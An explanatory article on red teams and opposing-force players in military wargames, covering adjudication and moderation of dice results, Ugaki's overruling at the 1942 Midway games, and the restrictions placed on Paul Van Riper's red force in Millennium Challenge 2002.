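# Red teams in military wargames: how adversary players are used, restricted and overruled, and what AI testing took from them

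## What an opposing-force player does in a wargame

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make the decisions. The players usually form two sides, a blue team that represents the organisation holding the game and an opposing force, or OPFOR, that represents its enemy. Armed forces use wargames to train commanders, look for faults in war plans and try out new ways of fighting before relying on them. The opposing players provide the resistance that a plan doesn't meet on paper and that the people who wrote it are badly placed to supply.

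"Red team" is a wider term than "opposing-force player" and covers anyone an organisation assigns to challenge its own plans or systems, either by acting as an adversary or by criticising them. The practice has spread from armed forces to computer security and, more recently, to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

NATO defines a war game as a simulation of a military operation by whatever means, without mentioning players. The UK Ministry of Defence, in its *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), prefers a definition in which events affect the players' decisions and are affected by them. By that definition, a simulation in which the opposing side's choices cannot change anything is hardly a wargame.

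### One move, from orders to report

The sponsor of a wargame is the office that pays for it, sets its question and receives its results. Designers build a scenario around the question, and a control cell (Americans often call it the white cell) runs the game. Its neutral staff set the rules and decide outcomes. In the classic layout, each side has its own table and the umpires have a third. Players learn only what the umpires think they would know in a real battle.

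Some wargames are built around hidden information. Between 1942 and 1945 the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit gamed submarine attacks on convoys. Players acting as escort commanders watched through a screen that hid the U-boats' tracks. The first games led the staff to theorize, correctly, that the U-boats were slipping in among the merchant ships rather than firing from outside the convoy.

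The red commander's job is to fight as the enemy would. Ian Sullivan, who plays that part in American games, describes it in *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* (2024). He leads a team of intelligence specialists, and they turn what they know of an adversary's weapons and doctrine into a campaign that the blue team has to beat. Afterwards he has to explain to the blue team why red acted as it did, tactfully enough that they listen.

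In an invented example, blue must seize a port and sends six transports through a strait. It needs at least four of them to carry enough troops to take the port. In another room, the red commander has already moved missile boats behind a headland and orders them to fire when the convoy appears. Both sides hand in their orders. The umpires see that the forces meet and turn to a table that the game's analysts drew up beforehand. Blue loses one transport on a die roll of 1, 2 or 3, two on a 4 or 5, and four on a 6.

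The umpire rolls a 6. Two transports survive and the landing fails.

When two sides' moves meet, the outcome depends on the method of adjudication, the process of deciding the result. Under rigid adjudication, the table determines the outcome. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the table but may change or overrule its result. Under free adjudication, the umpire uses professional judgement, and under consensual adjudication, the players and adjudicators decide together.

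Suppose this umpire works under semi-rigid rules and finds a roll of 6 too harsh. The average loss on the table is (3 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 4) / 6, or about 1.8 ships, so the umpire rounds to the nearest whole number and rules that blue has lost two. Four transports arrive, the port falls, and the report describes a costly but successful crossing. The ruling isn't absurd, but readers of the report learn only that the plan worked, not that it had a one in six chance of failing under the table. If the campaign needs three such crossings, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (5/6)³, about 42 per cent, but an umpire who moves every bad roll to the average reduces that chance to zero.

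The UK Ministry of Defence calls this practice moderation. It accepts that controllers use moderation to reach training objectives or soften extremes, but warns that this can easily lead to disregarding conclusions about how exposed a plan is to bad luck.

Letting the 6 stand can also mislead, because a sponsor who hears only that the convoy sank may drop a plan that would have got enough ships through five times out of six. One run of a game can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, so the Ministry recommends several runs with different players or starting conditions. A careful report on the strait would give the table, the roll and what followed from each.

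As a third option, the umpire can record the sinking, put the ships back on the map and let the landing go ahead, so that the officers who came to practise it can do so. This may be sensible, depending on what the game was for and whether the final report still includes the sinking.

A game's report matters because most of the people who act on the game did not attend it. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month British game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to move the army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game it took 34. One of the game's architects made sure that Parliament heard of the results, and planners reworked the mobilisation and the crossing. A Russian naval game of 1902–03 had no such effect. According to its report, the best way to defeat the Russian squadrons in the Far East was a surprise attack without a declaration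 of war, and Japan began the war that way at Port Arthur in February 1904. Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky had umpired the game, but he seems to have ignored its report.

### What a red victory means

Francis McHugh, who wrote a 1966 gaming manual for the US Naval War College, advised organisers to design each game for one main purpose, either to give commanders experience of making decisions or to give them information for decisions. The meaning of a red victory depends largely on which purpose the organisers choose.

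When a headquarters runs a wargame to learn about a war plan, a red victory suggests that the plan has a weakness. Someone then has to run more games or do calculations to find out how serious it is.

In a training exercise, a staff or unit practises what it would do in war, sometimes with real troops and vehicles in the field. A red victory is a lesson for the trainees rather than a judgement on the army's doctrine. The controllers can raise or lower the threat to suit the trainees, and may want them to lose. The UK Ministry of Defence cites an Israeli view that trainees must fail and be surprised to learn. Restarting the fight so that the unit can try again is a legitimate part of training.

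A concept experiment is a game or exercise held to find out whether a new way of fighting works. The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, observed in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) that an experiment fails only if nobody learns anything from it, even when the concept being tested fails. A red victory is therefore a result, and perhaps the most useful one an experiment can produce. General John Hyten, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, treated a red victory as a result when he said, as Sullivan reports, that a new joint concept "failed miserably" in a wargame against a red team that had studied the United States for twenty years. Restarting play after a defeat does more harm in an experiment than in training, because the defeat is what the experiment found.

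A demonstration shows an audience something its organisers already believe in. Events follow a set order, and the organisers treat a red victory as a mishap. This is acceptable if everyone knows they are watching a demonstration, but it is a problem if the organisers have called it an experiment. The Defense Science Board judged that this happened in Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American event.

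A wargame usually trains its players and yields some information about plans, whichever of the two it was built for. Two honest participants can therefore leave the same game with different ideas of what red's win meant, because one came to practise and the other came to find out whether a plan would work.

Practice also accounts for part of red's success. Sullivan played in twelve games in five years, nine of them as red commander. He says many blue players first see their own war plan in motion when the game starts. He thinks red's experience makes the games more instructive, which seems right for training. In an experiment, though, it complicates the results, because some of red's margin may come from the gap in practice rather than from a fault in the concept being tested.

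### Playing the enemy and criticising the plan

People who play the enemy are only one kind of red team. The Defense Science Board identified three.

Surrogate adversaries play the enemy. They include the opposing forces at the US Army's training centres, people who attack a computer network to test it, and engineers who invent ways to counter American weapons. Some imitate a particular enemy closely, while others have more freedom. For example, the US Navy set up a programme in the early 1970s to find weaknesses in its own missile submarines, and its members reason from physics and technology rather than from how a foreign admiral thinks.

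Devil's advocates criticise an organisation's assumptions and plans, and sometimes offer alternatives. The Board's example is a commission on ballistic missile threats that Donald Rumsfeld chaired in 1998. Its members examined the same data as the intelligence agencies, traced other paths that adversaries might take, and reached different conclusions.

The remaining type provides independent judgement. It is typically an advisory board that acts as a sounding board for the sponsor, and it often includes people who have held senior posts in industry or government.

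In all three, the organisation itself sets up the challenge, but outsiders may do similar work without being asked. The Board mentions an MIT professor's analysis of how Patriot missiles performed in the 1991 Gulf War, and calls such criticism "free red teaming".

British doctrine uses narrower terms. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) reserves "red team" for a group that analyses and challenges an organisation's plans and assumptions. A group that adopts the viewpoint of an adversary, or of another party with a stake in the outcome, is a "red cell". It may draft the enemy's plans, predict the enemy's reactions or play the enemy in a wargame. The Ministry notes that people often confuse the two terms. Americans would call a red cell playing the enemy in a wargame an opposing force. American usage also varies. In *Maximize Your Returns*, a US Army War College publication,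 red-team members are trained critics who join a staff's planning and do not play an enemy.

A critic and an opposing player produce different kinds of evidence. A critic argues that the convoy could run into missile boats in the strait, while an opposing player puts the boats there and fires as blue tries to stop them. Blue's commander can rebut or ignore the critic, but someone has to make a ruling to throw out the opposing player's result, and that ruling can leave a record.

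Unlike a critic, who may point out any flaw, an opposing player who represents a particular enemy has to stay within what that enemy could and plausibly would do. Otherwise, blue can fairly reply that the attack proves nothing. Sullivan finds that blue players also make this reply when it is unfair. He writes that wargames are full of stories about blue dismissing a red move because it "would never happen", or because red "cheated".

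### Where the name came from

Writers on red teams tend to claim old and distinguished origins for the practice, and several mix its history with the history of the name.

Playing against a thinking enemy under an umpire goes back to Prussia. According to *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019), a lieutenant named Georg Heinrich von Reisswitz devised a new type of wargame in the early 1820s and showed it to generals in 1824. Karl von Müffling, the chief of the general staff, exclaimed that it was not a game but "a school for war", and within weeks he had obtained a royal order that every regiment should buy a set and play regularly in winter. The British handbook of 2017 instead gives Müffling's words as "training for war" and credits the rules to Reisswitz and his father together.

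The CyberWire, a computer-security outlet, also credits the Prussian army with the terms "red team" and "blue team", but the use of these colours in later wargames is only weak evidence for this. The International Kriegsspiel Society illustrates a modern game inspired by the 1824 rules with red and blue pieces, but this doesn't establish which colours were used in the 1820s, or that anyone used the term "red team". English hobby players were setting a Red Army against a Blue one before the First World War. Red was not always the enemy's colour, since American planners before 1941 prepared for war with Japan under the title War Plan Orange.

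The better-supported account traces the name to the Cold War. Micah Zenko, who wrote the book *Red Team*, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event in New York that "red" stood for the Soviet Red Army, against which the United States and NATO planned in the 1950s and 1960s. NDU Press' review of *Red Team* gives the more practical explanation that military maps show friendly forces in blue and the enemy in red, so red-teaming means turning the map around. The two explanations are largely compatible, since for forty years the enemy on the map was usually the Soviet Union or one of its allies.

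The earliest printed use of "red team" that Zenko and his researchers found dates from 1963. A newspaper columnist described a Pentagon game in which a red team worked backwards from an end result to the decision behind it, which concerned the purchase of a bomber. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, called these people his devil's advocates. This suggests that the term covered critics of a purchase as well as players of the Soviet side from its first known appearance in print. Later summaries omit this detail. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites Zenko and another author for the statement that the US military applied the term in the 1960s when modelling Soviet behaviour, which is broadly right but incomplete.

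Red teaming is also often traced to the devil's advocate of the Catholic Church, the official who argued against a candidate for sainthood. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Friendly Fire* (2015), a review of Zenko's book, dates the office to the thirteenth century. The CyberWire cites the case of Lawrence Justinian, who died in 1456. Whichever date is right, the resemblance does not show that soldiers took the practice from the Church. The devil's advocate is in any case a forerunner of the critic rather than of the opposing player, whose forerunner is the Prussian officer at the other table.

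### How organisers can restrict the opposing force

In free play, each side chooses its own moves and either can win. In a scripted game, somebody fixes moves or outcomes in advance, or by instruction during play. Most games fall between the two, and organisers have five main ways of making a game more scripted. Here is how each would work in the strait.

- Organisers can limit red's forces. Red gets two missile boats where the real enemy has ten, or none at all.
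- They can forbid moves. Red keeps its boats but may not hide them behind the headland, or may not fire until the convoy has passed.
- They can withhold information. Red does not learn which strait the convoy will use, even if a real enemy's satellites would have seen it.
- They can change outcomes. Red fires, the umpire rolls a 6, and blue loses two ships and not four.
- They can restart play. The transports return to the map and the crossing begins again, perhaps with a new rule about missile boats.

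None of these is improper in itself. Withholding information, for instance, can make a test more realistic. The American missile-defence programme gave small groups of young officers and government engineers ordinary commercial equipment, withheld all classified information about the defences, and asked them to design ways of getting past. The restriction made the exercise valuable because the aim was to find out what an unsophisticated enemy could do without inside knowledge. The Defense Science Board reported that in several cases the groups' devices went on to flight tests.

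Every game needs some limits. If the opposing force has weapons that the real enemy lacks, the game tests the plan against the wrong enemy. Troops in the field need safety rules. If the opposing force sinks the whole fleet on the first morning of a week-long exercise, several hundred people may have nothing to practise for the rest of the week. The UK Ministry of Defence asks controllers to let the players' decisions drive events while making sure that the game meets its objectives, and concedes that this balance is difficult.

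How a limit on red affects the value of the result depends on the reason for it. If red has two missile boats because the real enemy has two, a blue victory is better evidence of how blue would do in a real fight than a victory over ten would be. If red has two so that the landing can start on Wednesday as planned, the organisers may still have chosen well, but blue's victory is weaker evidence. The sponsor can allow for that only if somebody wrote the reason down.

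## The Japanese games before Midway, 1942

In a wargame in May 1942, a Japanese admiral reduced the losses that the American side had inflicted on his fleet's aircraft carriers. A month later American aircraft destroyed the same carriers, and two others, at the Battle of Midway. Writers on wargaming have told the story ever since as a warning against overruling the opposing force. The usual version leaves out facts in the admiral's favour and depends on a book whose account of the battle contains serious errors.

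### The plan and the players

In 1942 the US Navy had a base on Midway, a small atoll about 1,100 miles north-west of Hawaii. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet, planned to seize it so that he could destroy the American carriers when they came to defend it. *The Battle of Midway* (Isom, 2000) describes a plan that involved almost 140 warships and a second attack in the Aleutian Islands, but whose striking power lay in four carriers, the Akagi, Kaga, Hiryu and Soryu, under Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo. The plan also assumed that the Americans would have to be lured into battle. The Japanese operations order stated that "the enemy lacks the will to fight", as quoted in *H-006-1*, an overview of the battle by Samuel Cox (2017), director of the US Navy's history office.

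Yamamoto hosted the games aboard the battleship Yamato from 1 to 4 May and invited the operation's senior commanders. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, ran them and served as chief umpire, according to curator Rob Doane in the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!*. Ugaki was therefore judging his own commander's plan. Some retellings exaggerate this conflict of interest. Matthew Caffrey, an American professor of wargaming, says Ugaki also commanded the carriers and overruled the umpires to benefit his own side. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a blog post that quotes and disputes Caffrey, says that Ugaki was the senior umpire and that Nagumo or officers from his staff played the carrier force. Nobody knows who played the Americans.

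Such games were routine. According to a chronology on Back to Normandy, Ugaki started an earlier series aboard the Yamato on 20 February, with two princes among the observers. In four days, the May games covered Midway, the Aleutians, Johnston Island and Hawaii, and then New Caledonia and Fiji. Few of the officers had had time to study the plan beforehand, so for many the games were a briefing and a rehearsal as well as a test.

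### Nine hits become three

Soon after the American side found the Japanese carriers, its player sent land-based bombers from Midway to attack them. An umpire rolled a pair of dice to decide how many bombs had struck, and got nine hits, enough to sink the Akagi and the Kaga. Ugaki overruled him and reduced the hits to three, sinking only the Kaga. The Kaga then reappeared when the players moved on to New Caledonia and Fiji.

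Doane gives this version. Caffrey's account is simpler and more damaging, because in it Ugaki reverses the loss of both carriers and the Japanese go on to capture Midway.

The UK Ministry of Defence would call Ugaki's first intervention moderation, and there is a reasonable case for what he did. The opening post of the same blog series, *Original Japanese Gaming of Midway, Pt 1 Introduction* (2011), argues that the umpires were correcting extreme dice results that would have invalidated the exercise. The officers had come to rehearse a long campaign, which would have been difficult after losing half their carriers near the start.

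Nobody now has the rule for converting dice throws into hits, so it is unclear whether nine hits was an extreme result. If the umpire simply counted the total of the two dice as hits, nine was ordinary, since two dice average seven and give nine or more in 10 cases out of 36, about 28 per cent. In that case, the rule itself would have made bombers far too accurate, and correcting one throw would leave it in place for the next attack. If the umpire instead looked up the throw in a table on which nine hits was rare, Ugaki was reducing an unusually high result.

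The return of the Kaga is a separate matter. A reader commenting on *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* summarises the argument of Alan Zimm, another writer on the subject, that the later operations were chart exercises and there was no point in playing them without the carrier. That is a fair reason for restoring a ship, and American controllers had to consider something similar when they reversed ship losses in Millennium Challenge 2002. But the reader adds that without the carrier the operation has to be changed or scrapped, which is in effect what happened. After losing four carriers at Midway, Japan postponed and then cancelled its operations against the South Pacific bases. The staff could have restored the Kaga so that the players could continue, and still reported that the next operation depended on her surviving this one.

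### Whether the ruling was realistic

On 4 June American B-17s from Midway found the Japanese carriers and bombed them from high altitude, much as in the game, but hit nothing. According to Cox, B-17s dropped more than 320 bombs on Japanese ships during the battle without a single hit. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the highest hit rate still compatible with no hits is three divided by the number of bombs, or a little under 1 per cent here. At that rate, nine hits would take about 960 bombs on average, and Ugaki's three would take about 320. This estimate is rough because bombs dropped together tend to miss together, but it suggests that Ugaki's correction was still generous to the Americans.

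Doane therefore considers the decision sound. He describes the bombers in the game only as land-based, while Caffrey identifies them as B-17s. Doane's defence is strongest if Caffrey is right, but it still has support if he is wrong, because the dive-bombers and torpedo planes based on Midway also failed to hit a carrier.

This evidence vindicates only the number, though, and Ugaki didn't have the evidence in May. According to Doane, he reasoned that the Americans would not be so aggressive and that the carriers could defend themselves if they were. The first reason was wrong, as American torpedo squadrons pressed their attacks until almost nobody was left to fly. The second held against the aircraft from Midway but failed against carrier dive-bombers, which wrecked the Akagi, Kaga and Soryu that morning and the Hiryu in the afternoon. Not every Japanese officer shared Ugaki's confidence,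 at least by June. According to the summary in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway Interrogation of Japanese Officials*, an officer of the Kaga told American interrogators that the force had expected attack by Midway's short-range aircraft once it came within 300 miles, and that it feared dive-bombing most.

### How far to trust Fuchida

Mitsuo Fuchida, who had led the air attack on Pearl Harbor, commanded the Akagi's air group and attended all four days of the games. He described them in *Midway, the battle that doomed Japan* (Fuchida and Okumiya, 1955), first published in Japanese in 1951. In the book, every operation goes through "without the slightest difficulty", largely because Ugaki kept setting aside the umpires' rulings. Doane writes that no surviving records or other accounts corroborate the ruling on the bombers, and he treats Fuchida as its only witness.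 That may be slightly too strict, because Fuchida's co-author, Masatake Okumiya, was also a naval aviator who took part in the operation. He may have supplied some of the detail, though their joint book still doesn't count as two independent accounts.

Fuchida made a much larger error in claiming that the Japanese carriers had a strike on deck and were within minutes of launching it when the American dive-bombers arrived. In *Shattered Sword* (2005), Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully checked this against the carriers' surviving flight logs. According to an essay at Wargame Space, the logs show fighters taking off and landing almost continually until 10.10 that morning. The bombers struck at about 10.20, and the crews could not have cleared the decks and brought up a strike in about ten minutes. Japanese specialists whom Parshall and Tully consulted dismissed the claims in Fuchida's book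 as "transparent lies".

Fuchida also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender aboard the USS Missouri. Other charges against him remain in dispute. Parshall (2010) set out several in *Reflecting on Fuchida, or "A Tale of Three Whoppers"*. Bennett (2013) replied in *Research & Debate* that the work was unsound and that Parshall had set out to discredit Fuchida, and Polmar (2017), in *Commentary*, sided with Bennett. A key point in that exchange was whether Fuchida had demanded another strike on Pearl Harbor, so resolving it for either side would not establish what happened aboard the Yamato.

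Fuchida had a motive for blaming headquarters. His Japanese readers were disillusioned with their wartime leaders, and Ugaki, who died on the day Japan announced its surrender, could not answer him. But this would be an odd story to invent. If Fuchida had used hindsight to make the games foretell the disaster, he would surely have made the attackers carrier dive-bombers. Instead, the Americans in his account use aircraft that turned out to be harmless to carriers, and Ugaki's ruling still leaves one Japanese carrier sunk. Parshall and Tully, who did more than anyone to damage Fuchida's reputation, are at least as critical of the games as he was, calling them "four days of scripted silliness". The ruling probably happened roughly as the book describes, though the exact numbers deserve less confidence.

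### The red player who "did exactly what Nimitz did"

Cox gives a different account in one bracketed sentence. He says the officer playing the Americans "did exactly what Nimitz did", with results remarkably close to the real battle, and that the umpire ruled the officer's actions "impossible" and brought the lost ships back. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, had learned of the Japanese plan from broken codes and other intelligence. He placed three carriers north-east of Midway to ambush Nagumo, whereas a player who sent bombers from the island itself was following a different plan.

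Both accounts could be true of different moments in four days of play, but they describe different kinds of restriction. Cutting nine hits to three changes the result of an attack but still lets it take place, whereas calling an ambush impossible forbids the move. Here, that would have removed from the game the American response that later defeated the plan. If Cox is right, complaints about B-17 accuracy are irrelevant, and the umpire's error was much more serious than the one in the familiar story.

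Cox gives no source for the sentence. He may have found the episode in *Shattered Sword*, which he praises and uses for most of his figures. Doane, whose whole article is about the games, mentions no carrier ambush and says that even the player's name is lost. Doane's article is good evidence of what Fuchida's book reports and of how well that report fits the bombers' later performance. Cox's sentence is a lead to follow up, but without a supporting document it isn't enough to establish that a Japanese officer foresaw the battle and was silenced.

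### The danger behind the dice

Caffrey concedes that Ugaki was right about the bombers in a narrow sense, but says the loss of the carriers should have made the staff ask what would happen if the Americans hit first, and whether Japan would have enough strength left to win. The answer doesn't depend on which aircraft scored the hits. The staff could have thrown out the B-17s' result and replayed the attack with carrier dive-bombers, or simply removed two carriers and seen whether the plan still worked. They had another reason to try this days after the games ended, when American carrier pilots sank one Japanese carrier and badly damaged another at the Battle of the Coral Sea.

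*More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* calls the charge of neglect "plainly false" and maintains that the games led to an order for Nagumo to keep half his torpedo bombers ready to attack ships in case American carriers appeared unexpectedly. The order is well attested. Isom describes it as a standing instruction from Yamamoto, and Cox also says that Nagumo had orders to hold his reserve for use against ships. The link to the games is plausible but less well supported, because the post cites no document for it and a careful commander might have given such an order without any game. Even if the games prompted it, the order dealt with how to strike back at American carriers, while Caffrey was asking what would happen if they struck first.

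Nagumo abandoned the precaution at 7.15 on the morning of 4 June, when he ordered crews to replace the torpedoes with bombs for a second attack on Midway. His reasons were understandable. The leader of the first attack had radioed that the island needed another, aircraft from Midway were attacking the fleet, and two and a half hours of searching had found no American ships. Thirteen minutes after the order, a search plane reported American ships.

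The post also calls the Midway-based aircraft a minor threat, which is true only if the measure is hits. Their attacks, together with those of the American carriers' torpedo squadrons, kept the Japanese carriers swerving and launching and recovering fighters for two and a half hours. Cox argues that this prevented them from bringing a counter-strike up on deck before the dive-bombers came. A game that reduced an air attack to a number of hits could not show this delay. Nine hits was too many, but zero would also have misled the players unless the umpires had imposed the delay as well.

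The staff kept looking for faults. According to Steeljaw Scribe's *Countdown to Midway*, a final round of games aboard the Yamato, ending on 25 May, uncovered a gap in the planned air search south of the line between Hawaii and Midway. Nagumo's carriers sailed two days later, and the American carriers took up position north-east of the atoll.

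## Millennium Challenge 2002: what the opposing force did and how it was restricted

Millennium Challenge 2002 was an American military experiment in which the player commanding the enemy sank much of a simulated US fleet in about ten minutes. The organisers put most of the ships back into play. Over the next two weeks they took over the enemy's decisions, and in the end scripted the enemy commander's death. People still dispute whether this amounted to rigging, but most of what the organisers did is well documented.

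The most detailed list of restrictions comes from Paul Van Riper, the retired US Marine Corps lieutenant general who played the enemy commander. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) usually gives the control cell's reason for each restriction and then rates how much it would hamper assessment of the concepts being tested. He dated the report 12 August, three days before the event ended. It stayed secret until 2024, when, according to the National Security Archive (2024), the Pentagon released part of it in response to a request made eleven years earlier.

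The report is a participant's complaint, and Van Riper calls his ratings subjective. It is still good evidence, because he quotes control's messages at length and rates several of his grievances as minor. For example, he thought a simulated news network biased towards blue would make little difference to the assessment. The organisers also confirmed some of the restrictions at a press briefing that September.

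### An experiment tied to a timetable

Millennium Challenge 2002 ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. U.S. Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that ran the event, reported in its final report that more than 13,500 personnel took part at 25 locations, and called it the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted. *Expeditionary Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, puts the cost at $250 million.

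Most of those 13,500 people made no decisions for either side. According to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), the blue team had 350 people, led by Lieutenant General B. B. Bell of the US Army, and the opposing force had 90. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) describes the event as largely a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staffs gave orders and computers simulated most of the fighting. Gary Luck, a retired general, led the control cell, and Brigadier General Jim Smith of the US Air Force directed the exercise.

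The scenario was set in 2007, in a Middle Eastern country whose weak government had lost control of a general in the south, played by Van Riper. The general had chemical and biological weapons, ties to several terrorist groups and forces on four disputed islands. Blue had to secure the shipping lanes, eliminate the weapons and end red's ambitions in the region. Many participants took the country to be Iraq or Iran.

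The main concept under test was rapid decisive operations, which was meant to finish in weeks a campaign that would otherwise take months. Two other concepts supported it. In effects-based operations, a commander chooses each action for its effect on the enemy as a whole, including the enemy's money, allies and public support. Operational net assessment, the intelligence work behind those choices, maps the connections between an enemy's political, economic and military systems so that a commander can see the likely effects of striking one of them. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, gave an example at the September briefing (U.S. Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Blue wanted to reduce the red general's oil revenue without wrecking the country's infrastructure, so it disabled the electrical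 supply that oil production depended on.

Congress had required the command to use live forces as well as simulated ones. Paratroopers of the 82nd Airborne Division would make a drop, marines would land from ships, and transport aircraft would deliver the Army's new Stryker armoured vehicles to an airstrip in California. In the scenario, these landings were a forced entry into red's territory. But the US was also fighting in Afghanistan, and the services could spare the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours.

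The experiment's landings had to take place on the planned days, on the available training grounds, whatever red had done by then. In a real war, a commander who found the landing zone too dangerous would wait or land somewhere else. If red played well enough to make a landing impossible in the experiment, the organisers would have to either waste the troops' time or interfere with the game.

### Unified Vision and the promise of free play

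Van Riper already distrusted the command. In 2001 he had played the leader of a landlocked regional power in Unified Vision, an earlier game that tested some of the same ideas. Zenko reports that at a crucial moment the controllers told Van Riper the United States had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles, although the blue commander had never known where they were. The controllers assumed that American sensors would be able to find them by the time of the scenario.

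Game designers often have to assume that future equipment will work. That assumption would have been reasonable in a game about what to do once the missiles were gone, but it was a poor one for testing whether better information leads to quick victories, because control gave blue the information that the concept was supposed to help it obtain.

The command then reported to Congress that Unified Vision had corroborated effects-based operations. Van Riper complained that this was untrue, and someone at the command promised him that next year's event would be "a free play and honest exercise". General Buck Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, chose Van Riper to lead the opposing force (OPFOR) again, partly because he thought Van Riper was devious. On 18 July 2002, six days before play began, Kernan told reporters, "The OPFOR has the ability to win here."

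### Why red struck first

Van Riper planned to keep blue unsure how far the southern general was acting for the country's Supreme Leader, who was played by a diplomat. He also planned to stop American forces from reaching the region, and to use weapons and methods that blue's advantages did little to counter.

Before the game started, control blocked much of the opposing force's effort to keep American forces out of the region. Seventeen days passed between the last preparatory session and the first day of play, and blue's forces moved in unopposed during that time. Van Riper had wanted to lay mines and fire missiles at American ships from unidentified merchant vessels. Control refused because blue could not revise its orders during those days, and control wanted play to begin with those orders unchanged. Van Riper expected the restriction to have a moderate effect on the assessment.

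The refusal also changed the battle that followed. By Van Riper's account, an American carrier group and an amphibious group were already in the Gulf when play started, because control had let them in. He could no longer fight them at the entrance, but they started within his reach. Zenko writes instead that Van Riper decided to attack as soon as a carrier group steamed into the Gulf.

Van Riper then received two documents. In one, sent on the eve of play, blue threatened to use "all necessary means" against a list of actions by his forces, even without armed conflict. The other, dated 25 July, set out eight demands and gave him until 10 a.m. Eastern time on 27 July to comply. According to Zenko, the eighth demand was surrender. Van Riper thought the country's political leaders could not accept that, and he expected blue to attack at the deadline.

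Van Riper had other reasons to strike first. The US government had recently announced a policy of pre-emption, under which it might strike a threatening state before that state attacked. Rapid decisive operations were designed to win quickly once blue had started, so an enemy who waited for the first blow might not get a chance to strike back. Van Riper had twice tried to open talks and failed. On 26 July he rehearsed his attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and blue did not react. Early the next morning a second American amphibious group passed through the strait. He wrote that he "saw no option except to strike Blue first".

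This reasoning is sound given what red could see, but the game had hidden or removed some of the alternatives. Van Riper points out that the organisers could not have let negotiations succeed, since the landings had to go ahead. Control staff also told him afterwards that blue had sent many messages aimed at red that never reached his team. A real general in his position might have had more reason to hesitate.

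### The attack

While preparing the strike, red gave blue little to intercept. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and control towers directed aircraft with flashing lights instead of the usual radio. The signal to attack was a coded message in the call to prayer, according to a Guardian passage that a reader quotes below Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008).

The opposing force launched missiles from land, from commercial ships and from aircraft flying low without radio. According to Zenko, speedboats packed with explosives attacked at the same time. The volume of fire overwhelmed Aegis, the radar and missile system that protects American carrier groups. Van Riper recalled that the attack was over in "five, maybe ten minutes."

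Van Riper attributes little of the victory to the speedboats, although retellings often credit them with much of it. His report lists small boats among several unconventional weapons that had "minimal effects" over the course of the event. A reporter at the September briefing also cited him as saying that cruise missiles caused most of blue's naval losses.

Blue had some warning of the attack. An American intelligence summary written for the game, dated 15 July, reported that red's pilots were training to hit a major American vessel with many weapons at nearly the same time. Cash said that he and his colleagues, who could see both sides, saw the attack coming and wondered why Bell's staff did not. Bell himself had apparently sensed it from talking with his fellow commanders.

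### Nineteen ships, sixteen or four

Published accounts differ on how many ships were sunk. The Guardian reported sixteen. Zenko gives nineteen, as does *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, a newspaper article by Jones, the researcher who had requested Van Riper's report.

The report has a table comparing a retired naval officer's verdicts on the ships that red hit with control's rulings. The officer had thirty years' experience in surface warfare and had commanded a unit that teaches sailors damage control. He judged from the simulated missile hits whether each ship would have been destroyed or put out of action. Control accepted the destruction of four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and ruled that several ships the officer had counted as lost were fully operational.

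Nineteen is probably the officer's original total, because Jones gives that figure alongside the four ships that stayed sunk. The officer later reduced his total to eighteen. The controllers had found that a fault in the linked simulations prevented blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, so he removed every hit by such a missile, which restored only the cruiser Antietam. Eighteen is therefore the best estimate of how many ships the simulation sank, though only four of the losses counted in the game.

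The figure of sixteen is harder to explain. It may leave out some ships that the retired officer considered out of action but still afloat, or it may be an early press figure. The Tenth Man Podcast breaks the losses down into one carrier, ten cruisers and five amphibious ships, which adds up to sixteen but looks unreliable. Ten cruisers is implausibly many for one carrier's escort, and the retired officer counted four amphibious ships, although Zenko also gives five.

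Luck told Kernan about the attack by telephone. Troops were waiting at Fort Bragg, Fort Irwin and off San Diego for landings that a sunken fleet could not support. "I didn't have a lot of choice," Kernan told Zenko. He had the ships refloated, and blue, now better prepared, beat off red's later attacks.

At the briefing, Kernan gave a further reason to distrust the losses. The real ships in the landings had to keep to approved lanes close to the Californian coast, and the computers moved their simulated counterparts to matching positions just off red's shore. The Navy would normally have stayed beyond the horizon. Some of the ships' automatic defences had also kept firing at civilian traffic in the simulation, so the controllers had switched them off. The retired officer's recount removed the missiles that came from aircraft, but it left the ships too close to shore and did not test how they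 would have fared with all their defences working against missiles from land and sea.

Kernan therefore had good grounds for questioning the result and a practical need to restart, but neither explains the number four. According to Van Riper, control worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for blue to continue. That figure reflects what the timetable required. To correct the estimate of the battle, control would have had to move the fleet over the horizon, restore its defences and run the attack again. Van Riper warned that the simulation's results and control's rulings would lead to different assessments of the concepts, and that rulings on air and land forces had the same problem for the rest of the event.

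### Quiet nights and missiles from the future

Red had been fighting under other limits from the first day. Between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, control treated play as "non-experimental", and red could launch a significant attack only in response to blue. Control said that blue's side had too few people, including the operators who enter orders into the simulation, to run the game around the clock. Van Riper expected the rule to affect the assessment significantly.

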